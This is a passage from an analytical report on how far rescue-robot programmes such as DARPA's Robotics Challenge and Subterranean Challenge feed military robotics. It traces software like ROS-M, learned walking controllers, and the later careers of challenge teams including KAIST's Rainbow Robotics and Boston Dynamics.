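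A robot has to work out where it is and how fast it is moving, which engineers call odometry. Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, and an enemy may jam it on a battlefield, so the robot combines camera images, laser scans and motion sensors. A walking robot can also use the angles of its joints to estimate how far each step has carried it. Nearly all of this applies to both rescue and military missions. DARPA's RACER programme, which began developing self-driving software for off-road combat vehicles in 2021, assumes that GPS is unreliable or missing, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. Accuracy matters more for targeting, because an error of a few metres could send a missile into the wrong room. SubT accepted any report that placed an object within five metres of its true position, which is close enough for a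 rescuer to start looking.

The robot combines its scans into a map while it estimates its position, since each depends on the other. A fire crew and an infantry squad would both like to see a building's layout before they go in, but the map does not show who is inside.

Traversability software scores each patch of ground by how hard it would be for a particular robot to cross. The scores usually come from a model trained on patches that people have labelled or on the robot's own experience. Stairs that stop a wheeled robot may be easy for one with legs, so a different robot can use the same method but needs its own scores. Rescue robots can move slowly through rubble, whereas DARPA (2022) wanted RACER vehicles to cross rough country at least as fast as a human driver. In combat, a smooth, dry hillside may be the worst place to drive because the enemy can see it.

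A planner then looks for a route. When the layout is unknown, the robot can head for a frontier, the edge between mapped and unmapped space, and repeat this until it has explored the whole area. Several SubT teams used this method, and soldiers could use it to scout a tunnel with few changes. Vehicles that fight together need a planner that also coordinates their movements, because one has to move while the others cover it.

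Handling objects matters a great deal in rescue, as the DRC's tasks with doors, valves and drills showed, and it also matters in bomb disposal and in dragging the wounded to safety. It matters much less for shooting, because aiming a machine gun on a motorised mount is easier than closing a robotic hand round a valve. SubT's robots only had to find objects, not handle them.

### What a weapon adds

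The part of SubT closest to weapons work was the object-detection software. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the winning team trained a neural network on 40,007 hand-labelled images of backpacks, ropes, helmets and other objects on DARPA's list. The largest group, 6,477 images, showed the mannequins that stood in for survivors. Another detector searched thermal images for patches at the temperature DARPA specified for a survivor. An army could train the same kind of network on pictures of tanks or of people with rifles.

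A military detector would face problems that the CERBERUS team did not have. CERBERUS improved its detector by collecting the images that fooled it, such as objects in clutter, in smoke or against a background of similar colour. Soldiers in camouflage create such images on purpose, and they adapt when the detector gets better. A mannequin in a mine simply counted as a survivor, but a soldier has to know whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or someone trying to surrender. A wrong report used up one of a SubT team's limited attempts, while a wrong identification by a weapon could kill someone.

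An armed robot also needs fire control, the hardware and software that aim the weapon and stop it firing by accident. The Army spent far longer testing this on SWORDS than it had spent fitting the gun. The weapon also needs a legal review. Members of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the United States, which has not joined, conducts its own reviews. Rescue software does little to shorten the testing or the legal review.

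The gap is much narrower for a weapon that only has to reach its target. Betaflight is free flight-control software for small drones, and Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in kamikaze drones, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* Once such a drone can fly where its pilot wants, the manufacturer mostly has to add explosives.

Autonomous ground vehicles still need a person's approval to fire. On 15 October 2026 DARPA tested four RACER vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, at the request of the US command in Europe. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one vehicle climbing a hill while the others waited. Halfway up it spotted a possible target and stopped. Two more came forward in support, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles drove and searched by themselves,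 but a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", as quoted in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware). By that account they were not autonomous weapon systems. The division of work closely resembles SubT, where robots searched and one person judged what they had found.

### Learning to walk in simulation

For a long time, engineers wrote walking controllers by hand. They used a simplified model of the robot to work out where the next foot should go, and the robot could stumble when the ground did not behave like the model. Most now train the controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Frey and colleagues describe the method, which goes roughly like this:

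1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, with its weights, joints and motors, and run many copies at once on a graphics chip.
2. A small neural network reads the robot's joint angles and movement, and sometimes the shape of the ground ahead. It outputs a target position for each joint, and an ordinary motor controller turns the targets into forces.
3. The simulator gives a reward for good walking, such as keeping to the speed that the operator asked for. A training algorithm adjusts the network to earn more.
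4. The simulator keeps varying details such as friction and weight. The network has to cope with the whole range, and the engineers hope that the real robot falls somewhere within it.
5. Engineers copy the network to the real robot, where it often works without further training.

The algorithm searches for the controller that maximizes E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the random variations.

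The training method transfers well between robots because the robot's body enters it almost entirely through the simulator. To train a different robot, engineers describe its body to the simulator, measure how its motors respond, adjust the rewards and run the training again. Frey and colleagues report that the same core algorithms have worked on robots with a wide range of shapes. The trained network transfers less easily. Even on its own robot it is a compromise, because it has learned to cope with many slightly different bodies.

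Nothing in the method depends on what the robot is for. An arms company could add a rifle's weight to the simulated robot, treat the recoil as a shove and train it to stay upright. It might not need to, because commercial four-legged robots that already walk were on sale for about $30,000 to $90,000 in 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army, West Point hit milestone with robotics project* reports that American military engineers added their own navigation software to four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots. The project aimed to make infantry platoons at least ten times as effective.

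Simulators still cannot reproduce feet tangled in undergrowth or sinking into soft ground. Proving that a learned controller is safe is also unsolved. Most civilian buyers can accept a robot that occasionally falls over, but an army that hesitated over arming a slow tracked vehicle would find it harder to approve a gun on a robot whose balance nobody can guarantee.

Rescue programmes contributed modestly to this progress. The DRC showed how badly two-legged robots coped, and Frey and colleagues think this helped push the field towards four-legged ones. The simulators that made the training practical came largely from outside these programmes, including from the chip company Nvidia.

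### The Gazebo simulator

DARPA adapted the Gazebo simulator for the DRC, and SubT used it again. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes a Virtual Track in which each team uploaded its software, one package per robot, to an online service built on Gazebo that simulated the whole run. This let groups without money or robots compete, and nine teams reached the virtual final.

Gazebo is open to everyone, including defence contractors. It presumably saves them time, but it would save a company building warehouse robots just as much. For training walking controllers, many researchers have moved to simulators that run on graphics chips, such as Nvidia's Isaac Gym.

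### From ROS to ROS-M

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is an open collection of software that began as a civilian project. It carries messages between the programs on a robot, and does not run the computer as Windows does. A mapping program can therefore use laser scans with little information about the scanner. A team can replace one program and keep the rest, or borrow a program from someone else.

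CERBERUS won SubT with robots that all ran ROS. To pass ROS messages between the robots and the base, it used NimbRo Network, a package from the Bonn team that had built Momaro for the earlier DRC.

ROS-Military, or ROS-M, is the US military's version of the Robot Operating System (ROS). The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes a trusted community of government and industry developers who collect reusable packages for military robots. The Ground Vehicle Systems Center (GVSC), an Army laboratory in Michigan, is behind much of this work. Towler and Bries (2018), in *ROS-Military*, set out the plan for a central registry of defence robot software with common standards, which they expected to greatly speed up the development of autonomous vehicles. According to Robotics & Automation News (2021), ROS-M appeals to the Pentagon because it offers the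 benefits of open-source development while keeping the code under tight control.

Companies contribute to the registry. In 2021 Neya Systems added an off-road route planner that it had tested in a project on robotic combat vehicles (Helfrich, 2021). The Army also has its own library of navigation and control software, the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), which builds on ROS-M. The fullest account of its use, Aliotta's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* (2021), reports that more than 40 organisations outside the laboratory had used it, and that the Army had put it on supply trucks that follow a leader and on the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Marines adopted it for their uncrewed missile launchers, the ROGUE vehicles, according to MilitarySpot's *Marines Adopt Army Autonomous Software for ROGUE Vehicles* (2021).

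Most of the money comes from the Army. The Office of Naval Research and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported related work at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The Pentagon also paid for a move to the newer ROS 2, because support for the version ROS-M was built on was due to end in 2025. Public accounts of users date mostly from 2021 and 2022, so the number of users may be quite different now. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, which proposes limits on releasing the riskiest code, still described ROS-M in 2026 as a channel through which civilian software reaches military robots.

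ROS-M is the clearest case of capability transfer in software. ROS gave the Army a ready-made way for a robot's programs to exchange data, and the Army could hire engineers who had learned ROS at university. Even so, it spent years building a registry, common standards and a group of trusted developers around this free software. This fits Maaike Verbruggen's view that adapting civilian technology is much of the work. ROS-M is weaker evidence against rescue programmes in particular, because roboticists of every kind use ROS and it would exist without those programmes. Civilians have also gained something from the Army's work. The Army gave its data recording tool to the whole ROS community, and students at an annual competition in Michigan used RTK to drive their vehicles.

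### The Subterranean Challenge

SubT lasted three years and cost $82 million, a little less than the DRC. It drew more than 300 people in 20 teams from 11 countries. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), written by one of the teams, DARPA wanted robots that could quickly map and search underground spaces for "civilian and military first responders". Timothy Chung managed both the contest and DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, according to Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, so the agency almost certainly knew the contest had military uses.

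The teams searched mine tunnels in August 2019 and a multi-storey underground structure in February 2020. DARPA cancelled a third event planned for caves. The September 2021 final combined all three settings in one course inside a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

DARPA placed 40 objects on the final course, including mannequins, mobile phones, backpacks, fire extinguishers and rooms full of gas. Each team had 60 minutes and scored a point for each report that named the right kind of object and gave its location to within five metres. Teams could submit only a limited number of reports, which discouraged guessing. Only one human supervisor could communicate with the robots once they were on the course.

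| Team | Points | Robots | DARPA funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | Four-legged, flying, one wheeled | Yes |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | Tracked, four-legged, flying | Yes |
| MARBLE | 18 | Four-legged, wheeled | Yes |
| Explorer | 17 | Wheeled, flying, one four-legged | Yes |
| CoSTAR | 13 | Four-legged, wheeled, tracked, flying | Yes |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | Wheeled, tracked, legged, flying | After the first two events |
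| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | Wheeled, tracked, flying | No |
| Robotika | 2 | Wheeled | No |

CERBERUS, an international team led from universities in Switzerland, Norway and the United States, won the $2 million prize on a tiebreaker. It had reported its last object with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61, from Australia's national science agency, had under 30 seconds left. *ArtPlanner* (2023) notes that every funded team brought at least one legged robot. The two teams that came last had neither legged robots nor funding, so the effect of legs cannot be separated from the effect of funding in these results.

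A robot in SubT could be out of contact for far longer than one in the DRC. To prepare for this, CERBERUS had some of its four-legged robots carry 245-gram radio relays, which they set down when the supervisor told them to. A wheeled robot trailed up to 300 metres of fibre-optic cable and acted as a hub. The robots continuously sent essential data, such as their positions and finds, but only the one the supervisor had selected could send video.

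The supervisor could also give a robot a time limit for exploring beyond radio range, after which it had to come back. If the robot found something, it stored the location and transmitted it on its return. The supervisor then looked at the picture, accepted, rejected or corrected the identification, and decided whether to use one of the team's attempts on it.

This way of working developed during the contest. In the early events the CERBERUS supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there, and operator errors made up a large share of the team's mistakes, as they had in the DRC. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that CSIRO Data61's robots could at first only follow waypoints and depended on an unreliable radio network. The team then prioritized autonomy over better radios, and its most successful robots worked out of range for long periods.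 *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that MARBLE, which finished third, also used robots that could work alone and a network for when they met.

### When the radio fails

Frey and colleagues argue that robots need to make many decisions for themselves both underground and in combat, because rock blocks fast radio links and enemies jam them. A cable has enough capacity, but its reach is limited and an enemy can attack it. They conclude that legged robots need advanced autonomy "without human-in-the-loop control". If they are right, making rescue robots better at working alone also helps armies build better robots for war. This is a stronger link than the door-opening and stair-climbing that worried critics of the DRC, because it concerns software and a problem that most civilian robots don't have.

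SubT strongly supports the underground half of the argument, since three of its best teams came to rely on robots that could work out of contact. The military half is also sound, and some of the overlap is direct because armies go into tunnels too. *GVSC and West Point Advance Ground Vehicle Autonomy* (West Point Association of Graduates, 2021) lists autonomous tunnel exploration, the Robotic Combat Vehicle and the move to ROS 2 in a single programme of cooperation.

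A team that loses its signal in a mine can drop another relay, and nobody will interfere with it. But in combat, an enemy can destroy the relay, or move a jammer when the robots change their route. CERBERUS's relays would therefore help soldiers less than its practice of sending robots off with a time limit and collecting their findings later.

The conclusion about humans in the loop is too broad. SubT's robots walked, mapped and searched without a person, but a person checked what they found before it counted. Delay did little harm, because a survivor found while the robot was out of range was still there when the report reached the supervisor some minutes late. The contest therefore showed that a robot can move without human control when the radio fails, but not that it can safely make an irreversible decision.

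For reconnaissance, an army only needs a robot that can go out, look around and come back with what it saw, as the SubT robots did. In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent RACER vehicles on long scouting trips in an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) quotes the programme's manager, Stuart Young, as saying that robots could replace human scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory.

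SubT's effect on these vehicles is harder to establish. Carnegie Mellon University fielded a SubT team, described in *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023), and was also one of RACER's first three contractors, so some methods could have moved across within the university. But *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program*, from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, traces RACER to PerceptOR and UPI, two earlier DARPA programmes in off-road driving, neither of them a rescue contest. The military had been working on robots that find their own way across country before SubT began, and it would probably have continued without it.

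Losing radio contact is a bigger problem for an armed robot than for a scout. An armed robot can hold its fire until the link returns, but by then the target may have moved or shot at it. As these robots get better at travelling alone, they will meet enemies while out of contact more often, and it will be more tempting to let them fire without an operator's approval. At Fort Knox, the operator received the vehicles' findings and could reply, so the test did not cover a vehicle that finds a target while out of contact.

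## Do the people and companies transfer? What became of the challenge teams

Google bought two organisations central to the DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) shortly before its Trials in December 2013: SCHAFT, the Japanese team that went on to win the Trials, and Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas. According to Popular Science's *Start Your Humanoids*, Google had already hired members of the top-scoring teams in DARPA's two driverless car races for its own car programme, and the DRC doubled as "an open audition".

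Besides software, a company that hires a robotics team gets people who know which approaches failed and why, and little of that knowledge is published. If rescue programmes prepare robots for war, some of the DRC's engineers should have ended up working for armies. Some have, though usually by routes that started before the contest.

### Where ten entrants went

The top finishers and the best-known names are the easiest to follow.

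| Entrant | In the DRC | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Won the Finals | The laboratory's spin-off company makes factory robots and helped build a four-legged robot for the South Korean Army |
| IHMC | Second | Still a research institute. It has built humanoids partly with US Navy money, and its robotics leader left in 2022 for a start-up that makes humanoids for factories |
| Carnegie Mellon | Third | Still a university centre, now working on DARPA's RACER vehicles. Uber hired about 40 of its staff in 2015 |
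| University of Bonn | Fourth | Still a university group, and the winner of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Fifth | Still a NASA laboratory. It led the CoSTAR team in SubT |
| MIT | Sixth | The team's leader joined Toyota's research institute and kept his professorship |
| Virginia Tech | Finalist | Still a university group |
| Lockheed Martin | Finalist | An arms company before and after |
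| SCHAFT | Won the Trials | Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed it in 2018 |
| Boston Dynamics | Built Atlas | Has belonged to Google, SoftBank and Hyundai |

Seven of the ten are still universities or research institutes. Lockheed Martin is the only arms company, Boston Dynamics sells mainly to industry, and SCHAFT no longer exists. Judged by type of organization, hardly any left rescue robots to make weapons, but at least five have since done work that armed forces paid for: KAIST through its spin-off, IHMC, Carnegie Mellon, Boston Dynamics and Lockheed Martin.

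Some of the five would have done such work anyway. Lockheed Martin was already a defense contractor, and Carnegie Mellon's work on RACER continued its older off-road driving projects for DARPA. Some people went the opposite way, including Gill Pratt, who had run the DRC and left DARPA for Toyota in 2015.

The ten include only eight of the 23 finalists. Most of the other fifteen were university groups with many student members, and students take jobs all over the industry without anyone announcing it. Military work is also easier to spot than most other work, because armies tend to put out press releases when they receive new robots. So we can't conclude from five out of ten that half of all rescue roboticists end up working for armies.

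Histories like these can show that people do move from rescue work to military work and roughly how long the move takes, but not how often it happens. Finding that out would require tracing the members of all 23 teams and comparing them with roboticists of the same age who never entered the contest. Without the comparison, a high number of moves might only mean that armies hire a lot of roboticists.

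### From Hubo to the Army's four-legged robot

The longest chain starts at KAIST, where researchers built Hubo, South Korea's first two-legged humanoid, in 2004. The laboratory's core team founded Rainbow Robotics in 2011, as Lee Junhyung reports in *The Place That Created the 'Lee Jae-myung Robot'*. The founders included Jun Ho Oh, who later led the team that won the DRC, and Lee Jeong-ho, who had joined the laboratory in 2002 and became chief executive. The DRC began a year after the company was founded, so it did not create the company.

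For a time, about half of Rainbow's sales came from motorised telescope mounts. It sold a considerable number of these for defence, so it had military customers well before it had a military robot. In 2019 it started to develop collaborative robots, jointed arms that can work beside people without a safety fence, and it had one on sale eighteen months later. Lee Junhyung credits the speed to the company's experience with humanoids. Rainbow also makes nearly all the expensive parts itself, including the controllers, motors and brakes.

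In October 2021 the company showed a four-legged robot, the RBQ-5, at a defence exhibition in Seoul. Lee Jae-myung, then a presidential candidate and now president, caused a small scandal by pushing it over. The company's chief executive said that robots like this had not yet found their main uses, but saw many possibilities in "military and rescue applications".

Military use came quickly. In April 2022 Rainbow agreed to work on defence robots with Hyundai Rotem. Aju Daily's report on the agreement described growing demand for robots on battlefields and in disaster areas, and noted that Rainbow had already won a military project for four-legged surveillance robots. That August, Hyundai Rotem signed a contract to develop a four-legged robot for counter-terrorism, as Asia Economy reported in *Four-legged robot for counter-terrorism operations to be introduced*. It was the first project in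 a scheme that gives developers two years to turn new technology into something the forces can try.

Hyundai Rotem and Rainbow kept to the schedule, and the Army received the prototypes on 7 August 2024. Rainbow described them in a press release as the first four-legged robots delivered to the South Korean military. Han Kyung-ho, an official at the country's arms procurement agency, said the agency would "continue to apply civilian technologies to the defense sector" through such projects (Cho and Lim, *Army deploys four-legged counterterrorism robot for test operations*).

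*KADEX 2024* (Majumdar, 2024), an exhibition report for the defence publisher Janes, describes four robots. Each weighed 40 kilograms, walked at up to 4 kilometres an hour, carried up to 10 kilograms and ran for about 90 minutes. Each could detect a person 500 metres away by day and 100 metres at night. The Army could fit them with an arm to open doors or carry mines, or with a pistol that a soldier would fire remotely. They could also launch stun grenades and tear gas.

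A special forces command and a front-line division then had six months to try out the robots, according to The Korea Times' *Arms agency test-deploys multi-legged counter-terrorism robot* (2024). The special forces would send the robot into a building to look for threats before going in themselves. Cho and Lim report that the trial would also test how well it suppressed an enemy with its pistol, while Hyeon-woo Oh, in *Rainbow Robotics develops 4-legged counter-terrorism robot*, says the makers could add the pistol later. Either way, a soldier would control the weapon.

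Financial News (2026), a Korean business daily, reported in May 2026 that the robot had proved useful in the trial and that the forces had chosen it for an urgent purchase, with deployment to follow in 2027. The newspaper sums up Hyundai Rotem's plan as "From Reconnaissance to Engagement on a Single Platform". Reports from the time date the delivery to August 2024, though the newspaper gives January.

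Hyundai Rotem has not won the order yet. In July 2026 the Korean business daily Edaily reported that the procurement agency had only begun drafting its purchase plan, that it would hold an open tender early in 2027, and that Hyundai Rotem and Hanwha Aerospace were the likely main rivals. If that timetable holds, the robot will have taken two years to develop and about two more to get from the end of its trial to a tender. Maaike Verbruggen had named slow procurement as one of the obstacles to transfer, and the South Korean scheme removed that obstacle only for the prototype.

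### What the contest contributed

It is hard to say what the DRC itself added to this transfer. People from KAIST helped build a military robot, probably using some of their methods for building motors and keeping a robot upright. But the team had been learning those things since the early 2000s, mostly with Korean money. The contest gave it a prize, a reputation and a hard test. The team won with a two-legged robot, while the one the Army tried has four legs. The victory probably made Rainbow a more attractive partner, but nobody has shown that Hyundai Rotem chose the company for that reason.

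The Army also had other suppliers to choose from. Mandal reports in *Hanwha's Arion-SMET UGV selected for Korean army requirement* that the Arion-SMET will be the Army's first operational uncrewed ground vehicle. Hanwha took no part in the DRC. For a four-legged robot, the Army could have chosen the Vision 60, which LIG D&A acquired when it bought the American maker, Ghost Robotics, in 2024, as Choi reports. Without Rainbow, the Army would probably have tried a different four-legged robot, perhaps a little later. Rainbow may therefore have only saved the Army a little time and given it a supplier that could carry out repairs within the country.

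KAIST has worked with the armed forces without the DRC team's help. KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim's Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* describes a humanoid called PIBOT that steered a ship in a trial with the South Korean Navy. The researchers came from the School of Electrical Engineering, not from Oh's laboratory. Like the DRC's humanoids, PIBOT is based on the idea that a robot shaped like a person can work in places built for people, but that idea is much older than the contest. In 2018, academics threatened to boycott KAIST over a separate project with Hanwha.

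Oh, who led the winning team, now works for Samsung, a maker of phones and televisions. Samsung had been buying shares in Rainbow, the company he helped to found, and at the end of 2024 it moved to become the largest shareholder and put him in charge of a new robotics office. Rainbow has worked for the Army, so whether this case counts as a transfer to the military depends on whether one counts people or companies.

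Hyundai Rotem is still building on what it learned. Asia Economy's *Hyundai Rotem Wins Consecutive National Physical AI Projects* reports that in May 2026 the company won a contract from the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research body, for a simulator and a modular robot. The robot will have four legs with detachable wheels and carry an arm or explosive detectors. Its onboard computer will let it keep making decisions if it loses contact with a central server. The company also won a contract from the industry ministry for software that lets one person direct several kinds of robot in ordinary language. Until now, operators have had to enter fixed commands for one robot at a time, which was one of Shay's objections to armed ground robots.

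### SCHAFT and the people who would rather not

SCHAFT's history is nearly the reverse of Rainbow's. After Google bought it, SCHAFT turned down DARPA's funding, and Google later withdrew it from the contest. The company never gave an official reason. Popular Science suggested that staying in could have led Google to accept more Pentagon money just after announcing that it would take no new military contracts. A member of a rival team called the withdrawal good news for the other teams and said SCHAFT's robot would have finished the course easily.

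Alphabet never sold SCHAFT's robot, so no army, fire brigade or power station got it, and it closed SCHAFT in 2018. Critics of military funding could cite SCHAFT as a team that turned the money down, but the case also shows the risk of depending on an owner with other priorities. Robin Murphy had warned that companies would not build rescue robots for such a small market, and Google lost interest even though it could easily have afforded to build them.

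Google's reluctance to work for the Pentagon did not last. Within four years it was helping with Project Maven, and it left only after its employees protested. A buyer's policy can keep a team away from weapons work only until the buyer changes the policy, and the engineers have little say in that once they have sold the company.

Alexander Leonessa of Virginia Tech, who did not want to develop robots for military objectives, made an individual choice and stayed in academia. But engineers at his university had built a humanoid firefighting robot with money from the Office of Naval Research, and in November 2014 it turned a hose on a fire aboard a decommissioned Navy ship. Putting out a fire below deck is clearly rescue work, and it is also useful to a navy at war. Peter Singer would probably say that researchers in this position are kidding themselves. Leonessa could reply that he ruled out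 military objectives and never promised to avoid military funding, which is a narrower commitment but one that a researcher can keep.

### Boston Dynamics and its three owners

Boston Dynamics relied largely on US military research contracts before 2013, and has had three owners since. Google bought it in December 2013 and sold it to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in 2017. At the end of 2020, Hyundai Motor Group agreed to buy it in a deal that Lee Junhyung puts at 1 trillion won, or a little under $1 billion.

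Boston Dynamics' customers changed along with its owners. The company began selling Spot, its four-legged robot, to companies that wanted to inspect their sites, and Hyeon-woo Oh reports that one patrols a Hyundai car plant in South Korea. It has retired the hydraulic Atlas of the DRC and replaced it with an electric model designed for car assembly, which Hyundai plans to put to work at a plant in the United States in 2028. Military buyers now matter much less than they did in 2013, though American military engineers at West Point have used four Spots. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and several other manufacturers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots.

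On this evidence, Boston Dynamics, which built the DRC's standard robot, moved away from the military. But its present owner, Hyundai Motor Group, also owns Hyundai Rotem, which offers a four-legged robot with a pistol. Boston Dynamics has promised not to arm its own four-legged robot, though that pledge does not cover Hyundai Rotem.

In 2026 the South Korean military also took an interest in the group's civilian side. The country has fewer young men to conscript each year, and the defence ministry was considering Hyundai's robots for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics near the front, according to *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall* (Shin, 2026). The candidates were Spot, a small wheeled platform called MobED, and the X-ble Shoulder, a wearable frame that reduces the strain of lifting. eWeek's *South Korea Looks to Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Shrink*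 adds that nobody expected these systems to carry weapons.

On 14 August Hyundai signed an agreement with the Army and the industry ministry, the Korean daily ETNews reports (Ham, 2026). Its stated aims were to make up for falling troop numbers, keep soldiers safer and make support work more efficient. The parties are considering trials in warehouse automation, moving supplies and guard inspections, and plan joint civilian-military research, according to the daily Seoul Shinmun (2026). They have agreed to cooperate, but the robots have yet to be proven in these roles.

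The arrangement is literally "noncombat", but a robot that spots an intruder on a guarded border may well show the people who do fire where to look, even though it does not fire at anyone itself. An agreement like this also removes several of the obstacles on Verbruggen's list. Hyundai's engineers will learn what soldiers need and how military conditions affect their machines, and the Army will get used to working with robots. If someone else in the group built an armed version, it could benefit from both kinds of experience.

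Kim (2026), writing for ZDNet Korea, describes the Army as a proving ground where Hyundai can check how reliable its robots are in real service. A robot that has survived a winter of sentry duty would also be easier to sell to a factory or a port. MobED's first work is in a setting more like Fukushima than a battlefield. On 30 November the news site Newspim reported that Hyundai and Kia had begun commercial deliveries, starting with safety checks at a facility that manages radioactive waste.

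## Which way does technology flow? The PackBot, Atlas and nuclear robots

The PackBot, which went into the reactor buildings at Fukushima, and Atlas, the standard robot of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, both grew out of military projects and moved into disaster work later. Critics of rescue programmes worry about the opposite path, in which robots built to save people end up fighting. Nuclear robots don't fit neatly into either pattern. Some came from neither armies nor rescue teams, but one of the organisations that now helps to develop nuclear robots also makes nuclear warheads.

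### The PackBot

The PackBot came out of DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robot programme. iRobot built the prototype, called Urbie (short for "urban robot"), with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and two universities. According to NASA, it was originally meant for military scouting in cities. Soldiers could throw it through a window, and it could climb stairs and survive a fall from a balcony. These abilities also made it useful in earthquake-damaged buildings.

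Space research contributed too. JPL's *NASA Technology Looks Inside Japan's Nuclear Reactor* (2011) traces the PackBot's frame and motors to Rocky-7, a test vehicle for the Mars rovers. Tim Ohm, an engineer who had worked on Rocky-7's frame and motors, later joined iRobot. The PackBot's wheels then inspired those of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, and the same machine shop made both. NASA likes to show that its spending has benefits on Earth, so it may overstate its contribution. But Ohm carried a chassis design from one employer to the next, which is a fairly clear case of capability transfer.

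The idea of using robots in civilian disasters had entered the military's DARPA programme before the PackBot existed. John Blitch, who ran the programme, had been at the scene of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and afterwards he changed his master's thesis to robots for disasters. Robin Murphy, who co-supervised the thesis, recalls in CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016) that the programme's logo showed a pile of rubble as well as a city because Blitch was thinking of dual use. Blitch later founded CRASAR, a centre for rescue robotics.

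Rescuers at the World Trade Center started using small robots shortly after midnight on 12 September 2001. After the search ended, New York's engineers used them to inspect an underground retaining wall until 2 October, when the last one wore out. There were no survivors left for the robots to find, but they got two to three times further into the rubble than a camera on a pole. The PackBot worked at the edge of the site and played only a small part.

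In July 2002, ten months after PackBots were used in the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, the Army sent them to Afghanistan. NASA traces the deployment to General Jack Keane, the Army's vice chief of staff, who saw pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and did not understand why they were still doing this when the military had spent so much on robots. Soldiers who had never trained with the PackBot were soon using it to search caves and bunkers and to cross minefields. The Army had paid for the robot and would almost certainly have used it even if it had never been sent to the World Trade Center.

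The rescuers' lessons about operating robots may have been worth more to an army than any changes they made to the machine. Murphy writes that before 2001, researchers assumed a robot should take an order, do the job and come back, and that one person could run several. At disasters, the responders wanted to see what the robot saw and change the plan as they went. One person driving a robot through rubble and looking around at the same time could miss a victim. Jenny Burke, then a doctoral student, later summed up her findings as two heads being nine times better than one.

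Any army that hoped to have one soldier control a group of robots could have used that finding. There is no sign that any did, and bomb squads in Iraq could have learned the same thing on their own. The teams in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge eventually avoided the problem by letting the robots drive themselves.

By the time of the Fukushima accident, the PackBot had nearly nine years of military service behind it. Rash (2011), in *Repurposed iRobot Military ‘PackBots’ Enter Damaged Japanese Nuclear Plant*, describes how iRobot's executives, who were at a trade show in Singapore, decided within hours of the earthquake to send robots. Engineers worked through the night to refit military machines, and six of the engineers flew to Japan as instructors. The training took two weeks, and the plant's staff then practised for a few days. On 17 April, 37 days after the earthquake, two PackBots entered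 the buildings of reactors 3 and 1. Their sensors, designed for chemical spills, measured radiation, oxygen and hydrogen, among other things. iRobot charged nothing, and also sent two Warriors, larger military robots that could lift 200 pounds.

By Murphy's count, people used robots at 49 disasters in 17 countries between the World Trade Center attack and 2016. They used ground robots at 24 of them, mostly the same models as in 2001: the PackBot, the TALON and the Inuktun, a small robot of the type used to inspect pipes. So for fifteen years rescuers relied largely on designs that other customers had paid for.

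### Atlas

Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics, began with one-legged hopping robots in the 1980s. His later robots were hydraulic, with a pump that forced oil into pistons to move the legs. This gave them a lot of power for their weight. One of them was the four-legged BigDog. Its successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), was meant to carry gear for troops on foot. Scientific American reported that DARPA and the Marine Corps gave Boston Dynamics $32 million and 30 months to deliver a prototype.

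Dock's (2012) *Marines test robot at Joint Base Myer-Henderson Hall* reports that the company showed the LS3 to the head of the Marine Corps and the director of DARPA in September 2012. But the robot was hard to repair in the field, and its noise was a serious fault in a machine meant to follow soldiers. According to IBTimes UK's *US Marines reboot Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot for military action*, the Marines shelved it in December 2015 after spending $42 million.

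Atlas, a two-legged robot, came from an Army project to test protective clothing. The Army wanted a robotic mannequin, called PETMAN, that could move like a soldier inside a protective suit while testers exposed the suit to chemical weapons. In 2008 the Defense Department asked a committee of experts whether anyone could build it. The National Research Council's *Soldier Protective Clothing and Equipment* (2008) concluded that engineers could meet most of the requirements individually, but not all of them together. The Army and Boston Dynamics went ahead and developed a strong humanoid with a wide range of motion.

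In an April 2012 notice, reposted on the contract-notice site SAM Daily (2012), DARPA cited PETMAN as the background to the humanoid for its Robotics Challenge. Boston Dynamics was to build about eight identical robots, each with two legs, a torso, an onboard computer, two arms with hands, and a head full of sensors. The contract, signed that August, was worth $10,882,438, about a third as much as the LS3 contract. When DARPA introduced Atlas to the teams in July 2013, it described the robot as essentially "a physical shell" for their software.

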